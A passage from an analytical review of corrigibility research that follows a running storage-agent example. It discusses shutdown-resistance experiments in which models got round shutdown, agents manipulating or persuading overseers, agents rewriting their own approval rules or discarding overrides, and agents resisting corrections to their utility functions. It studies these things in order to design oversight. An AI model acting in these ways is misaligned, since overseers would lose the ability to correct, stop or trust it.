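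Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second fault. The first fault is more serious because it follows from the design's main aim, which is to make the agent behave exactly as if nobody will press its button. Such an agent has no reason to keep the button working.

### Agents that help to keep themselves correctable

Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, describes an agent that acts on the overseer's current preferences. It turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to, not because the press is evidence about some larger goal. It doesn't need a detailed model of human values to do this, because almost any model would predict that people want the off button to work and don't want the agent to lie to them.

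Christiano contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values. If the agent has those values slightly wrong, it and the overseer become opponents, and he warns that the same can happen with the kind of agent in the off-switch game.

His larger claim is that corrigible agents tend to become more corrigible. An agent with only a rough idea of the overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer wants it to understand them better, so it helps correct its own errors and builds successors that do the same. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. Designers therefore only have to make the agent roughly corrigible to begin with. If the storage agent has drawn a slightly wrong lesson from last month's overrides, it should help the overseer find the mistake.

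An agent can also change what the overseer wants. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines a valet who brings family photographs to an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his estate. The billionaire won't look at them all, so the valet can change the will by choosing which ones go on top. Banning deceit and threats doesn't help if a pleasant, truthful conversation would lead to the same result. Armstrong concludes that an agent can't avoid manipulating people in important, long-term decisions unless somebody has worked out what those people really value, and by then corrigibility adds little. Weaker forms of corrigibility could still be useful before then.

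In the comments on that article, Wei Dai turned this into an objection to the ravine. If the agent serves the overseer as they were at the start, nothing pulls it back after it has sincerely persuaded them of something false. If it serves the overseer as they are now, it can move the ravine by changing the overseer. Christiano replied that he meant the current overseer, and that the agent should influence them only in ways they want. He said an overseer who notices the agent trying to persuade them against their wishes can tell it to stop. He agreed that protecting people's values from gradual drift is a separate, open problem.

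Wei Dai's objection is serious for a storage agent because the agent writes the summaries its overseer reads. After a year of clear, accurate summaries that always lead with disk space, the overseer may care less about old contracts. The overseer would then override the agent less often, even though the agent would still stop whenever asked.

Christiano also concedes that if an agent has to learn corrigibility, it may fail in situations unlike its training. His argument is about what a corrigible agent would do next, and it doesn't show that training on overrides produces one.

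### Having no preference about when to stop

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes and criticises a different approach, proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press of the button if it prefers what happens without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what follows. His remedy is to let the agent prefer one course of events to another only if the two have the same length.

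Thornley's agent has no preference between options of different lengths, which differs from being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent will choose whichever option gets a small bonus. Thornley's agent still has no preference if someone adds a bonus to the longer option, because the lengths still differ. It therefore has no reason to extend its run, whatever it expects to achieve in the extra time.

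Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents to behave like this. They score a policy $\pi$ on two measures:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Neutrality}(\pi) &= -\sum_{l} P(L=l\mid\pi)\,\log_2 P(L=l\mid\pi)\\
\text{Usefulness}(\pi) &= \sum_{l} P(L=l\mid\pi)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C\mid L=l]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_l}[C\mid L=l]}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $L$ is the length of the run, $C$ is the number of coins the agent collects, and $\pi^*_l$ is the best policy for a run of length $l$. Neutrality is highest when every possible length is equally likely, and usefulness is highest when the agent does as well as possible in whatever time it has. In small grid worlds, the agents scored close to the maximum on both.

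Thorstad objects that such an agent wastes opportunities. Suppose a storage job normally lasts an hour, long enough to clear 10 folders, but the agent can extend it to a full night and clear 100. A perfectly neutral agent extends half its jobs, so it clears 55 folders on average instead of 100. It still gets the maximum Usefulness score, and the loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. The objection is sound, but the loss arises only when the agent chooses how long it runs, and a company might prefer to have a person decide that anyway.

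Thornley's remedy also covers only part of what overseers do. If the overseer archives a folder instead of letting the agent delete it, or changes the agent's instructions, the run may last just as long. The agent can then have a preference between the outcomes, and so a reason to resist. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences of the kind Thornley uses with the uncertainty of the off-switch game.

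Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem describes the cases that matter most. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about people should take it into account. This repeats the off-switch argument, so it works only while the agent thinks the person might know better.

### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) offer a guarantee for agents that learn when to defer. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the overseer chooses whether to trust it or oversee. If the agent asks and the overseer oversees, a correction or a shutdown can replace the agent's action. Otherwise the action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati deliberately gave the overseer no way to stop an agent that has chosen to act, so that they could study when an agent would accept oversight voluntarily.

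Their theorem states that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the overseer doesn't lose by it. It assumes that the two players' values share a common part $\Phi$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V^{\text{agent}} &= \Phi(\pi_{\text{agent}}, \pi_{\text{human}}) + g(\pi_{\text{human}})\\
V^{\text{human}} &= \Phi(\pi_{\text{agent}}, \pi_{\text{human}}) + h(\pi_{\text{agent}})
\end{aligned}
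$$

When the agent changes its policy, $g$ stays the same, so the agent can gain only if $\Phi$ rises. The overseer's value rises by the same amount, plus any change in $h$. Overman and Bayati also assume that $h$ doesn't fall when the agent asks less (they call this ask-burden), so the overseer can't lose.

The proof is correct, but its result depends mostly on the first assumption, which rules out an agent that gains at the overseer's expense. For example, a storage agent that earns a private point for each folder, including contracts, doesn't satisfy it.

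Designers can satisfy both assumptions by giving the two players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The theorem is then trivial, as Overman and Bayati more or less acknowledge. Somebody also has to list the unsafe actions, and if removing contracts isn't on the list, both players can get a perfect score while the contracts disappear.

They also proved a weaker result for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's private reward is at most $\kappa$ per step, the overseer can lose no more than $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, which is 40 when $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. In their grid world, the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 50 for stepping into lava, so even with private rewards no larger than the penalty for asking, the bound would allow a loss almost as bad as a step into lava.

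In that experiment, the agent's fixed route crossed lava in three places, and a program playing the overseer could only replace a dangerous step with a random safe one. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the players ended up asking and overseeing in 28% of steps. A second experiment used 144 office-style tasks with language models in both roles. These results show that two learning programs can coordinate when they share a goal. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

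### When human power to override becomes a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers agents that don't share the overseer's uncertainty at all. He calls an agent "settled" if it treats its goal as final and expects overrides neither to teach it anything about that goal nor to correct its mistakes in pursuing it. He argues that people's power to override such an agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal is. In the off-switch example, the limiting case is $p = 1$, where acting is worth 10 and deferring 9.5, so the agent loses half a point on every job by deferring to the overseer.

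The agent could try to avoid the loss from being overridden without attacking anyone, by making itself indispensable or influencing the people who can stop it. It might also comply if the alternatives would be worse for it.

Clark's most original claim is that a benevolent goal doesn't remove an agent's incentive to manipulate the people who can override it. Suppose the agent wants to maximise the total wellbeing of a company's 1,000 employees, two of whom can override it. Harming everyone would defeat its goal, but manipulating those two would reduce the total by at most their share, or 0.2%. If freedom from overrides would let the agent achieve an extra 5% of its goal, the gain would exceed the harm. For the harm to cancel out the gain, at least 50 of the 1,000 would need the power to override.

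The calculation assumes that wellbeing is additive, that manipulation harms only the people manipulated, and that the most the agent could achieve equals the employees' total wellbeing. Clark admits he has no evidence for the third assumption. The second is also doubtful, since the other 998 employees may be very unhappy if an AI system is secretly manipulating their colleagues.

The most important condition in Clark's argument is that the agent is settled. He exempts agents that are truly unsure of their goals, provided people judge well enough, and agents with incomplete preferences, such as those Thornley proposes. He accepts that nobody knows how common settled agents are, and that his argument shows only the direction of the incentive, not its strength.

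Experiments on language models don't settle this question. Thorstad reviews tests by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour. None of these experiments tested whether a model becomes less willing to stop after learning from many overrides. A direct test would train an agent on overrides and measure, at each stage, its accuracy and how often it gets round a stop.

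Until somebody runs that test, the off-switch arithmetic is a reason to focus the random audits described earlier on the deletions the agent is most sure about, and to show the agent the results. If the audits find that one in five of the agent's "99% certain" deletions did harm, and the agent learns from this, it should lower its estimate for such deletions to 0.8, where deferring is worth more than acting.

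## What counts as an agent rewriting its own oversight

An agent that stops whenever its overseer tells it to can still reduce the overseer's chances to intervene. For example, the storage agent might save a note that it no longer needs to ask about a certain folder, or leave contracts out of its monthly summary.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, examines whether such a system keeps the goals and limits that people authorised unless people authorise a change. By the same standard, an agent rewrites its own oversight when its output changes any part of the oversight arrangements without a decision by someone whose authority that output cannot alter.

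"Output" means everything the agent produces, including commands, file edits, messages, notes to itself and any behaviour that later becomes training data. The definition applies regardless of motive, because a careless edit to a log does as much damage as a deliberate one. The last clause covers agents that can change who counts as an approver. If the storage agent can add names to the list of people who can approve its updates, approval from someone it added proves nothing, even though a real person gave it.

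A party that could stop a change hasn't authorized it just by letting it happen. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) separates an agent's mandate, the revocable authority to act for somebody, from ownership, which includes the power to shut the agent down. One party can grant the mandate while another owns the agent. If the storage company rents its agent from a vendor, the vendor can switch it off at any time, but the company decides which folders need approval. If the agent drops that requirement, it has rewritten its oversight, even if the vendor notices and leaves it running.

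### Direct and indirect changes

An agent changes its oversight directly when it edits the permissions, logs, tests or software that people use to control it. It does so indirectly when it produces something ordinary, such as a note or report, that later changes how one of them works.

| What the storage agent does | What changes | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Gives itself access to the backups | Whether people can reverse a deletion | Direct |
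| Shortens the time the system keeps its logs | What goes into the record | Direct |
| Drops contracts from the tests for new versions | Who or what can catch a bad update | Direct |
| Saves a note about when it needs to ask | Which actions wait for approval | Indirect |
| Picks which past jobs go into its training data | What lesson the overrides teach | Indirect |
| Writes a summary that leaves out contracts | What the overseer sees | Indirect |

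A company can prevent most direct changes to an agent's oversight by denying the agent write access, but this doesn't work for indirect changes because the agent has to write notes and reports to do its job.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) counts influencing the operator as indirect self-modification. The paper adds that when an agent is part of the world it acts on, self-modification may have no clear definition, because no sharp boundary separates the agent from its environment. The definition above avoids some of this difficulty by drawing its boundary around the oversight arrangements, which a company can list.

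An agent can also weaken its oversight in ways that probably shouldn't count as rewriting it. If the agent does 300 good jobs in a row, the overseer may pay less attention to the next one. The agent's output caused this and nobody decided on it, but the rules, the records and what the overseer can see of the work haven't changed. If this counted as rewriting, good work would be an offence. The harm may be just as great, but limiting the agent's access won't help, while audits and planted errors might.

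### Four hard cases

Suppose the storage agent asks to delete something from a shared project folder. The overseer agrees, and the agent saves the rule "do not ask about this folder again". The overseer approved only one deletion, but the rule changes which actions wait for approval, so the agent has rewritten its own oversight. If the agent makes 30 more deletions there and the usual one in five are harmful, that makes six harmful deletions, of which the alert overseer would have stopped about five. The rule would be acceptable if the overseer had read it and chosen to save it.

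An agent might label an override as the overseer's mistake. It may well be right, since 40 of the alert overseer's 200 monthly overrides were on harmless jobs. The label is only an opinion if a person reads it before anything happens. But if the training software automatically discards every override the agent labels a mistake, the agent has changed what it learns from the overseer and so has rewritten its own oversight.

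Letting the agent label human overrides as mistakes can do a lot of damage even when most of the labels are correct. Suppose it labels all 40 overrides that really were mistakes, plus 30 justified overrides about contracts, because it treats old contracts as worthless. It is right in 40 of 70 cases, or 57%, but the software has discarded every override that could have taught the agent about contracts.

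The third case is harder for the definition. The agent writes a report on its month's work, and a manager reads it before deciding whether to release the next version. If the report is all the manager knows, the agent has largely settled the decision by choosing what to put in. The wording above misses this because the agent can't alter the manager's authority. The definition should therefore also require that the person have enough other evidence to reach a different decision, and that the agent's output can't alter that evidence. A random check of 50 jobs by somebody else might do, and the manager could then treat the agent's report as one source among others.

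Finally, suppose the agent learns when to ask for help. Each round of training may change which actions wait for approval, and nobody decides on those changes one by one. How much this matters depends on whether the overseer can step in unasked. In Overman and Bayati's game the overseer couldn't, so an agent that learned to ask less would also be removing the overseer's power to override it. One remedy is for people to fix a list of actions that always need approval and let the agent learn only to ask about others as well. (This isn't perfect, because an agent that asks about everything can exhaust its overseer.)

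People can't approve every small change, so they may have to approve a whole class of changes in advance. That is reasonable if somebody has set the limits of the class and can withdraw the permission, as with Ferreira's mandate. A general agreement that "the agent may improve itself" would be too broad, because it would authorise all four cases.

A program can apply such a decision. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes itself new rules after failures, and a separate program that the agent can't edit decides which ones last. When the program can replay old cases, a rule has to fix a failure without worsening results on a small sample of earlier work. Of 383 rules that the program rejected after such replays, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something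 that used to work.

This counts as a decision by the people who chose the criteria, but only about what the criteria measure, which here is how well the agent does its tasks. "Do not ask about this folder again" would probably meet the criteria, because an agent that doesn't wait for answers finishes more jobs.

### Automatic overseers trained on overrides

Overrides can also serve as training data for a program that takes over from the overseer. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with agents learning to play three Atari games. They treated three outcomes as catastrophic: letting the paddle get close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

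For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers recorded each situation, the agent's action and whether the person had blocked it. They used these records to train a classifier called the Blocker to make the same decisions. The person then left, and the Blocker supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

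The agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Dying at the right moment in this game lets an agent replay part of the level and score more points. With an earlier version of the Blocker, the agent found a way to die after 16 million frames that didn't resemble any of the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to what it would have been with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut deaths to a twentieth.

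They also tested agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but that nobody blocked once training was under way. These agents never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent gradually forgot to avoid the catastrophe and had to relearn by causing it again. Agents that had learned from past overrides therefore still needed something to block their bad actions.

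The cost in human time follows from a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong this was $0.8 \times 166 \times 120$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. An automatic overseer therefore takes the least human time to train when the agent still makes catastrophic mistakes often, and its training examples come from whatever that agent happened to do.

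In this experiment, the authority to block actions moved from a person to a classifier, the Blocker. People could still retrain the Blocker and set how readily it blocked. The agent weakened its oversight when it found deaths that the Blocker missed, but under the definition it didn't rewrite that oversight, because the researchers decided on the handover and the agent couldn't edit the Blocker. It would have rewritten its oversight if the Blocker had kept learning from the agent's play and treated everything it let through as safe. Each missed death would then have trained the Blocker to allow more deaths, without anyone deciding that it should.

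A Blocker for the storage agent would learn to allow the harmful jobs that the alert overseer misses, because the training data would label those jobs as fine. Even a perfect copy of this overseer, unaffected by fatigue, would miss them, and it would not account for next year's change in the retention rules.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a different kind of authority to a learned scheduler. A robot arm learns tasks such as inserting a USB plug, and needs frequent help while it is still bad at them. The scheduler chooses what controls the arm for the next stretch: the policy in training, a controller that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or a scripted program for the task. The scheduler can't assign control to a person, but a person can take control at any time, whatever the scheduler has chosen.

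The scheduler learns from the reward

$$R = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{j} r_{t+j} \;-\; c_{\text{help}} \;-\; c_{\text{dur}} \min\!\Big(\frac{k}{K},\, 1\Big)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $k$ is the length of the stretch, $K$ is a reference length, and $c_{\text{help}}$ is a charge that applies only when one of the two automatic helpers is in control. Because a scheduler that always chose a helper would never find out that the policy had improved, the system regularly makes the policy work unaided for a while.

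Across five tasks, the robot succeeded in 89.67% of test runs, against 83.67% for the best earlier methods. A person controlled it for only 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% when a human operator gave all the help. But the robot still received help from a person or a program for 56.04% of the steps, so human control fell mostly because programs took over the operator's routine work. On one task, however, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it learned.

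Here people gave up deciding when the robot needed routine help, what form that help took and when it should end. They kept the emergency takeover, so this isn't a case of an agent rewriting its own oversight either. But how well the takeover works depends on the person watching, and someone who controls one step in 130 gets little practice.

Of the two automatic overseers, the Blocker learned what a person found unacceptable, while the scheduler learned what gets the task done. The scheduler's reward has no term for human takeovers. That is fine for inserting a USB plug, but a similar scheduler that the storage company trained on points for folders cleared might learn to call for help when the agent was stuck and not when it was about to delete a contract, because the deletion would earn a point.

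### Which agents would change their own goals

So far the question has been whether an agent has changed its oversight. Theorists have also asked whether an agent would want to change itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagined an agent that can replace its own utility function (which does the job of a reward function here) at any step. They compared three ways of valuing an action:

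$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,\big]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\,\big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The agent's present utility function and policy are $u_t$ and $\pi$, and the ones it will have after the change are $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$. $V_t$ is the value of the rest of the future, measured by the present utility function. The hedonistic agent's $V$ is measured by whatever utility functions the agent will have later.

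Suppose the storage agent can score between 0 and 1 each day, averages 0.6 and has $\gamma = 0.9$, so its future is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. It finds a way to replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. The hedonistic agent judges the future by the new function, expects 10 and makes the change. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep working as before, expects 6 either way and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop working on folders. If the neglected drives would then score 0.1 a day by its present standards, the change is worth only $0.6 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.5$, so it keeps its goal.

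Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already concluded that an agent wouldn't choose to change its utility function, but assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer proof covers agents however they break ties. It doesn't cover an agent that tampers with the information it receives, such as a chess-playing agent that makes the program report a win.

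This is a problem as well as a benefit for an agent that is supposed to learn from overrides. The reasoning that leads a realistic agent to keep a good utility function also leads it to keep a bad one, and Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent will resist people who try to correct a mistaken utility function. If the function is meant to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. For example, a realistic storage agent that values clearing folders would foresee that overrides will make it value keeping contracts, which is a loss by its present standards.

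The proof also assumes that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that small errors can grow exponentially. If each choice may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$, then after $t$ steps of possible self-modification the loss in value can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The reason is discounting. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives almost no weight today to what happens in 60 days, so a modification that ruins everything from then on counts as only a tiny mistake. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the possible loss reaches 1 after about 45 steps and its maximum of 10, a total loss, after 67.

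An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or goals doesn't deteriorate in this way. If its goal has an error of 0.01, it loses at most $2 \times 0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.2$, however long it runs.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent along the way. Real agents make mistakes all the time, so people should be able to correct them, and it matters whether correction still works after an agent has changed itself.

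### Preserving the capacity to be corrected

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying agent must remain "teachable". After any series of changes it is allowed to make, it must still be able to take in a correction and apply it beyond the case that prompted it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Tests and restrictions deal with how the agent behaves now.
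2. A self-modifying agent can change which ideas it is able to represent, how strongly feedback moves it and which further changes it accepts.
3. Changes that improve its performance can damage these abilities, even if the agent has no wish to avoid correction.
4. The damage needn't show in its present behaviour.

An agent can therefore pass every test while becoming harder to correct. Wang and colleagues want each change to leave the agent at least as useful as before and keep its capacity for correction at or above a set minimum. They suggest measuring that capacity by giving the agent a fixed set of corrections and checking how far they carry over to new cases. Before and after each update, the storage company could correct the agent on the same 20 payroll folders and then check how it treats 100 payroll folders it has not seen.

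The third premise needs the most support, and the paper's own experiment gives it little. The experiment compared a small classifier that stopped training at a set limit with one that kept training. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After the same corrections, the first improved by 0.50 percentage points on new cases and the second by 0.44, each with an uncertainty of more than 0.3 points. Neither classifier modified itself, and Wang and colleagues present the experiment only as an illustration. Better support comes from research they cite, which found that neural networks can lose their ability to learn during long training.

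They also answer several objections, including that hard limits on what an agent may do are safer than relying on its ability to learn. They accept that limits are often the best immediate protection, but reply that limits don't ensure that the agent can learn a new rule when circumstances change. That seems right, though a company that tightly restricts the delete command can tolerate an agent that learns slowly for quite a while.

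Wang and colleagues also reject the objection that an agent is correctable by definition if it receives regular updates. They argue that an update can run without having much effect, for example if the agent treats each correction as an isolated exception. The storage agent would do this if it responded to every stop by protecting only the folder involved. They concede that staying teachable reduces performance, and compare this to keeping a safe braking distance.

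They acknowledge that the check enforcing these conditions is worthless if the agent can edit it, so the check has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. An agent that readily accepts corrections will also accept them from a careless overseer or from notes it wrote itself, so its capacity to learn is useful only when people control what it learns from.

### A system that edits its own improvement procedure

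Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built a system that comes close to the agents in these theories. A hyperagent is a program with two parts. One does a task, such as predicting whether a conference will accept a paper, and the other rewrites the program to improve it. The second part can also rewrite itself, so the system can change how it looks for improvements.

The system keeps an archive of versions. In each round it picks a promising version, has it produce a modified copy, scores the copy and adds it to the archive. After 100 rounds, the best versions predicted acceptance decisions on new papers with 71% accuracy. The first version had scored zero, partly because it didn't give its answers in the required format. When the researchers prevented the part that makes the modifications from changing, the score stayed at zero.

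The system's learned ways of improving itself also carried over to a new task. Zhang and colleagues used improving parts that had developed on paper reviews and robot training to improve the original task program at grading mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the program's score had risen from zero to 0.62. The original improving part did not raise the score in the same number of rounds.

The hyperagents wrote themselves a memory file and a program for tracking their scores without being told to keep records. In one entry, a hyperagent noted that its latest version accepted 94% of papers, attributed this to an earlier change that had gone too far, and planned stricter criteria. This is sensible, but it also means later versions learn from a history the agent wrote.

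Zhang and colleagues kept several things out of the system's reach:

- the program that scores each version
- the task data, with the final test questions hidden from the agents
- the underlying language model
- the number of rounds
- the rule for picking which version to build on, except in one extra experiment

They also ran the code in isolated containers with limits on time and computing power, and logged every change. They say the fixed parts are there for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the scores, and to keep the runs comparable.

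By this definition, the hyperagents rewrote much of themselves but not their oversight. Their memory files and score trackers could influence later versions, but the researchers scored the agents with a program that the agents couldn't edit. If a company instead judged new versions by the agent's own tracker, the agent would change its own oversight whenever it edited the tracker.

The extra experiment comes closer to an agent rewriting its own oversight. The newest hyperagent could rewrite the rule for picking which version to build on, so the agents gained some control over which of their changes survived. Starting from random choice, they devised more sophisticated rules and scored an average of 0.49 on new tasks, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had chosen to let the agents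 change this rule and kept the scoring fixed. A company that had only agreed to let its agent improve its code for sorting folders would not have agreed to such a change.

Zhang and colleagues would like future systems to modify more of themselves, including how they are evaluated. They note that every real system has some fixed boundary, and that agents may exploit weaknesses even in a scoring program they can't edit. If an agent can also edit the scoring program, a high score may come from better work or from altered scoring, and a manager who approves the next version based on that score is relying on evidence the agent could alter.

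## Change processes that keep people in charge

After a person stops a deletion, the storage company needs a way to change the agent without letting the agent decide any of the steps. Software engineers already use most of the parts of such a process to release ordinary programs.

### The contracts folder, step by step

When the overseer stops the agent from deleting the 2019 contracts folder, the software behind the stop button logs the information the agent had, the action it chose, how far it got, and who stopped it. The agent has no permission to write to this log, so it can't remove the entry or mark it as the overseer's mistake. The log should also show which jobs the overseer opened and left alone, because a completed deletion is evidence only if somebody looked at it and allowed it. But protecting the log doesn't stop the agent from choosing when and where to work. If it handles contracts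 at night, when a lenient overseer is on duty, the log will accurately record only that overseer's decisions.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records everything in such a log, including model responses, tool calls and changes to the agent's own rules. Components can add entries but can't alter old ones, and the software rebuilds the agent's working state from the log. In one demonstration run, the agent researched three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 entries, and a reader could trace each claim in the final memos back to the model call that produced it. But the agent's own components write many of those entries, and preventing changes to an entry doesn't make it accurate, so entries about overrides should come from outside the agent.

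Next, a person works out what went wrong, so that the company doesn't learn from mistaken overrides. The alert but jumpy overseer stops 40 harmless jobs a month, and some overrides at Vanderbilt called for staff training rather than a different alert. Asking the overseer takes a minute and reveals that the legal department must keep contracts for ten years. The agent can offer its own explanation, as long as that explanation doesn't automatically trigger any action. This step can't find harm that nobody noticed, so the company still needs random audits.

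Anyone, including the agent, can draft the change, since a draft has no effect by itself. The company then has to decide where to store the lesson. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that changes to prompts, memory and tools are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights. That favours a written rule or a check on the delete command for a lesson as clear as this one. Changing the weights is better suited to lessons that nobody can put into words.

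Replaying last month's jobs shows what a draft rule would have done. Suppose those jobs included 60 contracts folders, 45 of them less than ten years old, and the legal department confirms that it needed all 45 and none of the other 15.

| Draft rule | Folders protected | Needed folders still deleted | Folders kept for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep this folder | 1 | 44 | 0 |
| Keep all contracts | 60 | 0 | 15 |
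| Keep contracts less than ten years old | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison depends on asking the legal department. The overseer, who catches 80% of harmful jobs, would have stopped only 36 of those 45 deletions. If the engineers treated the other nine as approved, the best rule would appear to make nine mistakes.

A rule like this one is easy to replay because it either matches a folder or doesn't. When a change affects the model's own choices, engineers have to run the agent again. ActiveGraph can branch a past run at any entry. If a change comes at step 150 of a 200-step run, the branch reuses the recorded responses for the first 149 steps and requests new ones only from step 150 on. Nakajima suggests using these branches to test an agent's changes to itself, but has not tried it. Canale and Soulis found that failed jobs sometimes succeed on a rerun with nothing changed, so a single branch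 would prove little, and the company would need several runs with the change and several without. It would also need a copy of the storage system, because a branch's deletions would otherwise affect the real folders.

A person then approves or rejects the change. The approver should see the rule in plain words, the folders it would have protected, and who drafted it. Here the approver might be someone in the legal department who knows whether ten years is right. Requiring approval keeps the agent from giving itself a rule such as "do not ask about this folder again". The agent can still influence the decision through how it words a draft, and an approver can stop reading carefully.

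The approved rule goes into a numbered release, say version 14, and the agent doesn't change again until version 15, so people can trace every later mistake to a known version. Keeping the agent fixed between releases also removes a motive for it to steer the next lesson. Before version 14 takes over, the company can let it propose actions for a week while version 13 does the work. That week is a good time to move the overseer to a different drive and check that version 14's choices stay the same.

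Finally, the company keeps version 13 so that it can switch back. Switching back restores the old agent but not the folders that version 14 deleted. The company therefore has to keep backups for longer than people take to notice that something is missing, which could be years for an old contract.

### What three designs let the agent do

Developers have built systems that cover parts of this process. These systems differ mainly in how much they leave to the agent. In Structured Authority Injection, the planning agent can read the operator's standing orders but can't write them. Tran and colleagues sort these orders into three classes: constraints, which state limits ("robot 2's battery is critical"), priorities, which make tasks more urgent, and strategies, which specify how to divide the work. If orders conflict, constraints take precedence over priorities, and priorities over strategies.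 Software checks that each order is complete before the agent sees it, and removes it when it expires.

A priority or constraint attached to a job lapses when that job is finished. This works for a temporary condition, such as a robot's low battery. A ten-year rule for contracts would need to be attached to something that doesn't finish, or it would lapse once the first folder was done.

Tran and colleagues tested nine language models on eight simulated robot-planning problems, running each combination five times with and without an order. In one problem, a task lay in a sealed room that no robot could reach. Without an order, a planner sent a robot there and left it stuck for the rest of the run, while an order ruling out the task freed the robot for other work. Across the 71 comparisons they report, the success rate was higher with an order in 18, lower in 13 and the same in 40. In some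 cases it fell to zero, as when the model ASI1 dropped from 80% after an order to redirect a robot to a new urgent task. They left out one more comparison, in which DeepSeek-R1 used up its output limit before assigning any tasks.

The comparison also can't show that structured orders work better than ordinary messages, which is the paper's main argument for them, because the models in the other condition received no message. Tran and colleagues didn't attack the system to test whether an agent could get around the write protection. An agent that can read an order can still disobey it, so the storage company would also want a check on the delete command.

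Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, a framework from Google Cloud, leave the agent alone and correct its output in a separate layer. An expert describes in plain language what the agent got wrong in a particular case. A language model turns the description into a rule with exact conditions and a correction, and a program then checks that:

- the rule has a valid form
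- it matches the case that prompted it
- it doesn't match other cases in a sample that it wasn't meant to match

If a check fails, the language model revises the rule, up to three times. The checks are part of the program's code, so the model can't skip them. The expert then approves the rule or asks for changes, and the system backs up all the existing rules before saving the new one. People can switch a rule off without deleting it. Permanent changes to the agent or to the central rule book need approval from several administrators.

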